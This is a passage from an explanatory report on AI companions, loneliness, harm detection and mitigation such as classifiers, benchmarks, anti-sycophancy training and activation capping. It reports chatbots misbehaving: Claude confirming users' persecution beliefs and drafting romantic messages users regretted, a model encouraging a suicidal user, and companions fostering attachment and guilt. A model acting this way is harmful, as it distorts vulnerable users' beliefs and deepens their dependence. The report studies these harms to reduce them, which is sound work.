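| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Before and after talking to a companion | One session or longer | Less lonely afterward |
| Fang and colleagues | Different ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
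| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Li's trial, described by UBC | Chatbot or a daily sentence in a journal | 2 weeks | No advantage for the chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold versions of one model | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Slightly less lonely without AI |

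De Freitas and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of the longer trials mostly because the studies cover different lengths of time. A chatbot can make someone feel better the same evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later, and Li's trial found both results in the same students.

The comparison groups explain much of the rest. Suppose that any chatbot use, warm or cold, leads people to make one fewer phone call to a friend each week. Every group in Fang and colleagues' trial and in Kirk and colleagues' main comparison would then make one fewer call, so there would be no difference between groups. Only a trial that compares use with little or no use could detect the effect, and Zhao and colleagues' trial comes closest. It also studied people who had built AI into their routines, whereas new users have fewer habits for AI to displace.

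Guingrich and Graziano's study also had only about 78 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, over four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Its result makes it unlikely that three weeks of Replika greatly improves or worsens an average person's social life, but it can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

The studies also tested different products, which limits how far each result applies. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly wanted help with tasks, so their trial is poor evidence about romantic companions. It does suggest that a chatbot with no humanlike features could still give its users fewer reasons to talk to other people. When Kirk and colleagues varied chatbot warmth, participants' attachment changed much more clearly than their loneliness, so a design change that reduces dependence may do little to improve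 a user's social life.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a companion made one user in 20 lonelier by a full SD and had no effect on the other 19, the average change would be only 0.05 SD, which most of these trials would miss. They would also miss an equally large benefit to one user in 20. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This association doesn't show that companions caused the lower well-being. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that more vulnerable participants reported larger social effects, but only 31 of their Replika users were classed as more vulnerable.

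Age is one of the biggest differences between the people in these trials and those who prompt the most worry or hope about companions. Li's participants were university students, and the other trials mainly reflect adults who sign up for online research. A 13-year-old still learning how to make up after a quarrel might lose more by practicing on a chatbot that never takes offense. An older person who rarely leaves home might have few conversations for a chatbot to displace. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, told UBC that students have many other chances to meet people, but that companions could be valuable for isolated people such as elderly adults.

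## Detecting harm in private conversations

A trial with a few hundred participants will usually miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand. At that rate, a provider with 800 million users would have 800,000 affected users, and it has a record of what they typed. But finding them requires software that scans everyone's conversations, and most of the people it flags may be unharmed.

### What providers and outsiders can see

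A provider can see the text of a conversation, its time, which model replied and any rating the user gave. It can usually link conversations from one account, so it could notice that someone who used to ask for recipes at noon now writes for hours in the middle of the night. But it sees little of the user's life outside the chatbot. A message about wanting to disappear might come from someone in danger or from a novelist trying out a line, and the provider rarely learns what happened next.

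Researchers, regulators and families see much less. They can open their own accounts and study the replies, or ask users for copies of conversations, but they can't take a random sample of all users' conversations. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots. The commission relied on published literature and interviews.

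### From a definition to an alert

A provider that wants to find people who have become too attached to its chatbot first has to decide what counts as too attached. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. Saying goodnight to ChatGPT every evening probably wouldn't meet that definition, but giving up friends to talk to it would.

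Reviewers then use the definition to label example conversations, but even experts disagree on the labels. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered yes or no by coin toss. OpenAI did not report how often the clinicians agreed about whether the user was unwell, which may be harder to judge from text.

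Developers use labeled examples to build and check a classifier, software that sorts conversations into categories. The classifier typically gives each conversation a score and raises an alert when the score is above a threshold the provider has chosen. A lower threshold catches more people in trouble but also flags more people who are not.

An alert can lead to an automatic response, a review by an employee, or both. OpenAI (2025) describes software that switches a conversation to a different model when part of it shows signs of acute distress. Deciding what the chatbot should then say is part of product design.

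Finally, the provider has to measure its errors. It can find false alarms by checking a sample of alerts, but the cases it missed are hidden among all the conversations that raised no alert.

### What OpenAI's estimates count

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often signs of three problems appear in ChatGPT conversations. It gave each estimate as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. The last column below converts the user percentages to numbers of people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

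| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message percentages are lower than the user percentages because people in trouble also ask about ordinary things. If users with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

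*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) mistakenly gives the 0.15% as a share of "interactions" rather than users, which would be three times OpenAI's figure for messages. Its conclusion that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week still holds, because the 0.15% represents 1.2 million users who each had at least one.

These figures cover one period in 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved. When OpenAI announced further safety changes in May 2026, it called such cases rare but gave no new estimate of how many users they involve.

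### Why most alerts can be wrong

A classifier can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them are at risk of suicide. The classifier flags 95% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI's post does not give the equivalent figures for its system.

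Among 800 million people, of whom 1.2 million are at risk, a detector that catches 95% of those at risk flags 1.14 million of them and misses 60,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it adds about 8 million false alarms, so only one in eight of its 9.1 million alerts is correct. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because far more people are not at risk.

The provider could raise the threshold. At the stricter setting in the second row, about half the alerts are correct, but the system misses six times as many people.

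| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 99% | 1.14 million | 8 million | 60,000 |
| Stricter | 70% | 99.9% | 840,000 | 800,000 | 360,000 |

A second classifier could check the original 9.1 million alerts. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 1.08 million correct alerts and 80,000 false ones would remain. In practice, both might wrongly flag a realistic short story about suicide. Human reviewers would make different mistakes from the software, but at five minutes per alert, reading all 9.1 million would take about 19,000 full-time employees.

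The same problem affects estimates of how common a harm is. This classifier would flag 1.14% of users when only 0.15% were at risk. A provider can correct for the false alarms by having experts read a random sample of the alerts. Correcting for missed cases takes far more reading, because the 60,000 missed people are spread among 791 million others. Experts would have to read the conversations of about 13,000 unflagged people, on average, to find one who was missed.

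OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. Its published percentages could be too high if it counted many false alarms or too low if it missed many cases, and outsiders don't have the data to tell which.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Some harms are less visible than a crisis. A person might gradually let a chatbot decide what they believe, whom they blame or what they write to a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

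They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm:

- Reality distortion, such as when a chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against the user.
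- Value judgment distortion, such as when a user relies on the chatbot to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion, such as when a user has the chatbot write intimate messages and sends them unchanged.

They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a crisis.

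One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe and described what happened in each. Software then grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group. This let the researchers study patterns without viewing conversations they didn't have permission to see.

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. The percentages below are shares of conversations, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's percentages, which are shares of users or messages.

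| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |

Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was less common than for reality distortion, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about their marriage.

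In cases of reality distortion, Claude more often endorsed what the user already believed than made something up. It used words such as "CONFIRMED" to support stories of persecution, and most of these conversations escalated. In cases of action distortion, it wrote complete messages to romantic interests, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users came back to say they regretted sending the messages and that "it wasn't me".

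The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale two raters choosing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. Only 0.076% of conversations were rated severe, so if the software wrongly gave that rating to just one harmless conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false. The rate could also be too low, because the first screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

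The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, probably because those signs often included regret.

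A provider that looked for harm only in its badly rated conversations would therefore miss many of these cases. Training on the ratings might make them more common, as with the flattery that users rewarded in earlier experiments. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts and one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. This is a better result than raw user ratings would suggest, but the reward model still did not correct the problem.

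Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. New models that Anthropic had released shortly before may explain the rise, but the people leaving ratings may also have changed or become more willing to confide. The study covers only Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, so rates on a romantic companion app could be very different.

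### Tests with artificial users

A benchmark, or standard set of test cases, can show how a chatbot treats a lonely or attached user before any real person confides in it. Outsiders can run one too. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one, *INTIMA*, from 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI. They identified themes in the posts, such as grief, love and preferring the chatbot to people, and had three language models write 368 messages on those themes. Each tested model answered every message once, and another model graded the answers.

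In the INTIMA benchmark, all four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when a user expressed closeness, but it set few boundaries when users disclosed a vulnerability. That second result may not be bad, because INTIMA can count a follow-up question as an attempt to keep the user talking, even though a good friend would often ask one.

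Reviewing single messages also misses the effect of the earlier conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning et al., 2026) compared models' replies to equally intimate disclosures after different conversations. The earlier conversation changed the replies, especially whether the model accepted or challenged the user's way of seeing things. Much of the effect remained several turns after the simulated user had returned to small talk. On several measures, the models differed from human supporters most consistently while the user was pulling back in this way.

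In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. Claude Sonnet 4 played four adult characters, including a widowed retiree and a student living alone. In most conversations, the researchers told it to treat the chatbot more and more as a person, a loved one or a substitute for other people. Two models graded each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user).

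The graders ranked the eight models in almost the same order, with Claude Haiku 4.5 encouraging the user least and an older, fast version of Grok most. But the gap between those two varied by grader. The Grok model's average score was 7.1 times Haiku's when Claude Sonnet 4 graded and 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 did. In 10 of 24 planned comparisons, the two graders' scores also led to different conclusions about whether pressure from the user had significantly increased the behavior. GPT-5.2 rarely gave a zero, which left less room for its scores to rise. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single score, and favoritism by the Claude grader can't explain it, since a grader from a rival company produced nearly the same ranking.

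The artificial user in these conversations was unusually stubborn because it was instructed to keep escalating when the chatbot pushed back and never to have a moment of insight. This is a reasonable way to find a model's weak points, but it can't show whether a kind, firm reply would have helped a real person.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with a more responsive simulated user. This user is a model trained on real people's messages to AI companions and programmed to reveal more when the chatbot responds well and to withdraw when it lectures or judges. It had 500 conversations in Chinese and 500 in English with each of 28 chatbots. Models built for role-play finished near the bottom, as did GPT-4o, and the most common failure was a warm tone with little real support.

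CompanionBench counts it as a success when a user confides more deeply in a chatbot that has earned their trust. A researcher worried about dependence might see the same disclosure as a warning sign. The benchmarks have different standards for what a good companion does, and a provider could pick the one that suits its product.

| Benchmark | Who plays the user | Length | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
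| Kaffee and colleagues | No one; three models wrote fixed messages | One message | One model |
| Kwok and colleagues | A model following a planned pattern of disclosure | Many turns | Three models |
| Singh and colleagues | A model told to escalate | Up to 12 turns | Two models |
| Liu and colleagues | A model trained on real users' messages | 20 turns | Three models |

Real people can replace some of these models. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests how well models read emotions, people hold the conversations and label each turn. Where that would be unsafe, researchers can at least check how lifelike their simulated users are. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated patients who have depression with people in real conversations. Its rankings closely matched the preferences of 20 mental health professionals, but the paper also cites a study in which an AI grader's scores and experts' scores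 moved in opposite directions.

None of the four benchmarks in the table shows that people fare better with a higher-scoring chatbot. Liu and colleagues say they have no human baseline and leave predicting real outcomes to future work. Testing this would require giving people chatbots with different scores and following them for months. The four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots came close. Warmth changed attachment in that trial but not social health, so a benchmark that measures encouragement of companionship might predict how attached people become but reveal little about how lonely they are.

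### Investigating from outside

Donated conversations, such as the logs of delusional spirals, show what happened to real people, which benchmarks can't do. But people often donate logs because something went wrong, so researchers can't use them to estimate how common a harm is. Donors may also leave out the conversations that embarrass them most.

With test accounts, investigators create the conversations themselves, so they don't need access to users' private ones. An audit of how companion apps reply when users say goodbye used this method, and anyone can repeat the audit after an app update. The method's weakness is that a new account has no history with the chatbot. Testers also need to use the same product as the public, since a model can behave differently through the developers' interface.

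An auditor with access to a provider's records, whether by agreement or under a statute, could relabel a random sample of alerts, look for missed cases, and check whether the company acted on what it found. OpenAI has developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and an auditor could compare their results with real conversations.

Regulators can compel companies to provide information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The Commission can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but the results can take years to reach the public. It sent similar orders to social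 media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's findings in September 2024.

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protect children from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide or self-harm. Companies that fail to answer risk daily fines. Such demands work best when a company has already measured the problem, because a provider that has never tried to estimate emotional dependence among its users can truthfully reply that it has no figures.

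One remedy would be for every provider to measure the same thing. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so that other companies could apply them to their own conversations. A regulator could require companies to run these prompts and report only the totals, though it would need a way to check that they had done so properly. JCOTS recommends that legislators mandate transparency, partly because a lack of public data delayed action on social media.

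### What monitoring costs in privacy

Many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Monitoring that helps some of them also examines the confidences of everyone else.

How much privacy a user loses when a classifier checks messages for signs of harm depends on what the provider does with the result. The provider's computers already have to process a message to answer it, so a classifier that only changes the next reply reveals little more. Storing a note that the user may be suicidal creates a new and very sensitive record. Letting an employee read the conversation, or telling a parent or the police, exposes it to people the user never chose to tell.

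If only one alert in eight is correct, a provider could still reasonably show a crisis line to all 9.1 million people in the earlier example, since the 8 million who don't need it can ignore it. But sending the police to all their homes would be indefensible. The more intrusive the response, the more certain the provider needs to be, and the higher it should set its threshold. OpenAI described a similar distinction in August 2025, when it said its staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others and could refer those cases to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

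Privacy protection can also make harm harder to detect. Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see a belief growing over, say, 30 short chats. Their method also produces only totals and summaries, which can guide the training of the next model but can't help a person while their conversation is becoming harmful.

In 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT use "safety summaries", short notes about signs of serious risk in a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI limits them to rare, high-risk situations and keeps them for a limited time. In its own tests, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% when signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread across separate conversations. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes about people in crisis. The announcement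 does not mention any way for users to read or correct the summaries.

Monitoring may also change what people say. Someone who fears that mentioning suicide will bring a stranger into the conversation might stop mentioning it, or move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider can detect anything. There would then be fewer alerts even if just as many people were in danger. Providers could reduce that fear by telling users beforehand what triggers an alert, who might read the conversation and when anyone outside the company would hear about it.

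## Limits built into models and products

When a provider detects that someone is in trouble, it still has to change how its chatbot behaves. Some limits, such as a message pointing to a crisis line, depend on detection. Others apply to every user. For example, a company can train a model to flatter people less, or build an app that never sends notifications at night. Researchers and companies have often measured how such limits change a chatbot's replies, but much less often whether people end up better off.

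### Written rules of behavior

Large AI developers write documents describing how their models should behave and use these documents in training. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had revised its document, the Model Spec, to state more explicitly that models should respect and support users' relationships with other people. Under the revision, models should also avoid agreeing with ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That commitment would rule out scoring replies purely by conversation length, as Chai did, but OpenAI would still decide which conversation time is beneficial.

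Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains reasons more than it lists rules. Anthropic accepts that people may turn to Claude for emotional support, but wants Claude to show that it cares about them having other support too. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is close to the one Kirk and colleagues propose, and it is just as hard to apply to the shy man who came to prefer his companion to people.

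*AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a stricter instruction, under which Claude had to be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached to it or dependent on it. No chatbot can fully comply, because it can't control what users feel. A model that tries to may discourage ordinary friendliness.

Rules can also conflict with other instructions. A companion app's developer may instruct another company's model to play a jealous girlfriend, while that company wants the model to support the user's friendships. OpenAI uses a framework it calls the chain of command to decide whether instructions from OpenAI, the app's developer or the user should apply. A rule about friendships protects the app's user only if it takes priority over the instruction to act jealous.

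Even an undisputed rule may not produce the intended behavior. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by OpenAI staff, attributes a model's behavior both to deliberate design decisions and to how those decisions generalize, which is partly unintended. The useful evidence is therefore how often models follow the rules. OpenAI's October 2025 update came with three kinds of measurement.

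| Type of conversation | Undesired replies in everyday use | Undesired replies in hard cases, judged by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | −80% | −42% | 50% → 97% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | −52% | 77% → 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | −65% | −39% | 27% → 92% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the columns needn't match. Still, the gap is large. On the automated test for emotional reliance, undesired replies fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, whereas clinicians saw a drop of 42%. OpenAI uses the same written definitions to train the model and to score it, so a model can improve faster against those definitions than in clinicians' judgment. None of these figures measures dependence itself, because someone who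 gets better replies may still talk to ChatGPT all night.

Fraser and colleagues call OpenAI's approach world-leading in targeting the risks of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, but say it provides little accountability or transparency. OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the test cases and published the results.

### Training against sycophancy

A model trained on users' approval learns to agree with them, so one remedy is to train it on examples of holding its position. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy, which they defined as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The sycophancy tests used Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far smaller than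 the leading commercial chatbots.

Nearly all the methods the agents proposed to reduce sycophancy trained the model on its own answers. In a representative one, the model answers a question, and software adds a challenge, such as "Are you sure?" and a rival answer. The model then writes two continuations under different instructions, one that keeps to its answer and one that gives in. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Nobody rates the responses, so users' taste for flattery doesn't affect the training. But the method assumes that the model's first answer was right.

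Chen and colleagues report how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. For example, a model that scores 60 out of 100 before training and 70 afterward has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. In two sycophancy runs with the agents' full set of tools, the figures were 23% and 29%. The best method also improved results on a test the agents had not seen, in which users press a false assumption over several turns.

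A provider that chooses a method by test scores alone can end up with one that does worse in conversation. In another run, the agents could only try methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method beat the ordinary one on the sycophancy tests, but in simulated conversations of up to five turns it did worse than the ordinary one and barely better than the untrained model.

The training also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight problems, and math scores for seven. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged these abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Weaker instruction-following matters in a companion because a user may ask it to stop flirting or never to mention an ex-husband.

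The approach also worked on larger models, which matters because small ones may not be representative. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones they were designed for, and in separate runs the agents reduced all ten problems at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Deciding when a companion should hold its ground is a harder problem. A chatbot can check its answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but when someone writes that everyone at work dislikes them, it can't tell whether that's true, and either agreeing or disagreeing could do harm. Training a model only on examples of resisting pressure could also make it contradict people by reflex. A researcher raised this risk in a proposal for Chen and colleagues' work on deception, and suggested adding examples in which the pressure is toward the truth.

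### Capping internal activity

Developers can also intervene while a model is writing. Lu and colleagues, who found the direction in a model's activations that separates its ordinary assistant character from other roles, used it to limit persona drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for how assistant-like the activations may be:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, and τ (tau) is the minimum allowed value of h·v, which measures how assistant-like the activations are and has no maximum. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If h·v is 13, then h·v − τ is 3, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, and the formula changes nothing. If h·v is 4, then h·v − τ is −6, the smaller of −6 and 0 is −6, and the formula adds 6v, which raises h·v to 10.

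The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of 912,000 sampled answers, roughly the ordinary assistant's average. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that told the models to play harmful characters, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores for instruction following, knowledge, math or emotional intelligence. Before capping, such prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of replies harmful.

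The closest evidence on companionship comes from two replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to be with the user forever and never ask for that to change. In the other, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind. With capping, both models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognized the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. These are single cases with simulated users, and Lu and colleagues don't claim the capped replies were the best possible.

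Capping also assumes that the provider wants the model to act as an assistant, but a companion app sells a different character. Holding Maya, the teasing film lover, to the range of an office assistant might make her safer but also remove her personality. Her provider would need to find the direction that separates a good Maya from a harmful one, which is not the direction that Lu and colleagues measured.

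The minimum doesn't transfer between languages either. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the measurements in 31 languages with Qwen 3 32B. English was the only language in which the model's normal activations lay above the minimum set from English data. In the other 30, the cap would change the activations even when the model was behaving normally, and would change them most in languages with little text online. They measured only the activations and did not test how the cap would affect replies in those languages.

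The English direction carried over to other languages better than the English minimum did. In nine languages, pushing the model strongly toward the assistant end cut harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and strong pushes worked about equally well along the English direction and along each language's own. A provider might therefore be able to use the English direction for every language but would have to set the minimum separately for each.

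### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The reasoning is that people will grow less attached, and be harder to manipulate, if they keep in mind that the chatbot can't feel anything. This reasoning is most plausible for someone who is confused about what a chatbot is, such as a young child or a person whose chatbot has been claiming to be sentient.

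Most users already know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which some people saw a label saying they would talk to an AI, others saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Afterward, 98% of the control group correctly said they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw the label, so few people needed the label to know this. Nearly 30% of the control group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

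Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. Without the disclosure, people knew they were talking to software but not what it was trying to do. People who saw the disclosure exchanged more messages, so it didn't drive them away. The trial measured persuasion in a single chat, not attachment, but it suggests that a companion's users might learn more from being told that the company scores replies by how long they keep people talking.

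People can also stay attached to a companion they know is artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions, and found that this knowledge did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. People who post on Reddit about their companions probably have stronger feelings than most users, but they are also the users whom reminders that they are talking to an AI are supposed to help.

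UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue such reminders could do harm. They say people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell the whole school. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more, which would deepen their attachment. It could also hurt people who find comfort in a companion but are sad that it isn't a person. In the worst case, they warn, someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that a young person who died by suicide expressed in their last message.

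Their paper is an opinion piece, so the harm is as unproven as the benefit. According to Michigan State University (2026), the pair urge researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. They also think timing matters. A reminder during a chat about recipes may be harmless, but the same words could feel like a rejection just after someone has admitted to being lonely. Reminders sent on a fixed timer don't account for this difference.

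*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a different notice, which would appear when a conversation moves from help with a task to emotional support. A student who went to an AI coding tutor and ended up confiding in it might not have noticed the change, so the notice would at least give them new information. But it would also appear just as they had begun to say something difficult, and they might stop talking.

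### Claims of feeling and easy goodbyes

A chatbot can avoid creating false beliefs by not claiming to have feelings or to be the only one who understands the user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user in a romantic relationship with a companion called Alaric, which told them that it hurt to see them stuck. The message might be meant as encouragement, but it also gives the user a reason to look after Alaric's feelings.

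The British trial of warm and cold chatbots gives some support for restraint, since the warm versions left people more attached but no better off emotionally. However, the trial varied warmth as a whole, so its results don't isolate the effect of removing a chatbot's claims to have feelings while keeping it kind.

Limits are much harder to introduce once a relationship exists. The same user told Alaric that it used to send messages, gifts, flowers and poems, and that "you don't do those things anymore." To the user, a safety update may look like a partner losing interest. A provider can avoid much of this by setting limits before people become attached and telling existing users what will change and why.

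Goodbyes are an easier case because a rule that companions must say them plainly lets people leave when they have said they want to. The same rule should cover longer absences. Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions that describe themselves as hurt or afraid when users delete them or stop visiting, and of Replika users who feel guilt and shame about leaving.

### Responding to a crisis

In a crisis, a chatbot has to move from conversation to getting the person help. OpenAI trains its models to direct people to crisis lines and has made those lines easier to reach from ChatGPT. It also moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model partway through. This switch could change the chatbot's manner when a user who thinks of it as a friend most needs support.

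OpenAI's October 2025 post includes a sample reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges the fear, then states plainly that no aircraft can do this, without disputing what the person saw in the sky. It suggests a short breathing and attention exercise, then recommends contacting a mental health professional, a trusted friend or a doctor, and gives the number of the American crisis line. It ends by inviting the person to keep talking, which may prevent a frightened person from feeling abandoned but may also make it easier to put off calling the crisis line.

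OpenAI's figures measure the quality of such replies, not how many people called a crisis line or what happened when they did. Because safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, a crisis protocol should change how the chatbot behaves for the rest of the conversation.

Providers could connect users directly to a counselor or alert a person the user has chosen in advance. Counselors would be expensive. A single 20-minute conversation with each of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's suicide estimate would occupy 10,000 counselors full-time. Alerting a trusted contact costs the provider almost nothing, and the user consents by choosing one beforehand. But the loneliest users may have nobody to name, and others may now be afraid of the person they named last year. If seven alerts in eight are false alarms, a sister who gets three alerts in a month may also not answer the fourth.

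### Breaks, time limits, memory and notifications

OpenAI has added what it calls gentle reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. When it announced them, it published no figures on whether people stopped or how soon they came back. Users can easily dismiss the reminders, so they are nearly harmless but probably weak. They could help someone who has lost track of time, but they are unlikely to help someone who is awake at 3 a.m. because they are miserable, since that person already knows how late it is.

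A hard limit would end sessions more effectively, but it is unclear how much this would help. The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks gives little guidance on where to set a limit, because the benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used AI before the trial. A limit on each chat would miss delusional spirals that spread over many short chats, so a daily limit on the account would catch more. A daily limit would need an exception for people in crisis, but users might then mention suicide to keep the conversation going.

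Memory makes a companion hard to replace, so restricting it might reduce attachment. It would also stop a false belief from carrying over into new chats. But a chatbot with no memory can't detect that someone has sounded worse each night for a week, and OpenAI's safety summaries improved its responses by carrying that kind of information forward. A provider could keep short-term notes about danger and delete old personal disclosures after a set time. Namvarpour and colleagues call for memory that users control, which would let someone keep the name of a dead parent and delete a shared fantasy.

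Fraser and colleagues list unprompted messages from a companion among the features that strengthen the impression of a social presence. An app could send these messages only if the user asks for them, or limit them to practical matters, such as a reminder about a train, and leave out messages saying that the companion misses the user. This limit is among the easiest to build and test, because a provider can randomly turn the messages off for some new users and ask both groups a month later how they are. If the provider measured only whether people came back, the limit would look like a failure.

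### When a chatbot is someone's only friend

Suppose a man moves to a new city after a divorce and talks to an AI companion most evenings for two months. One night he writes that it is his only friend.

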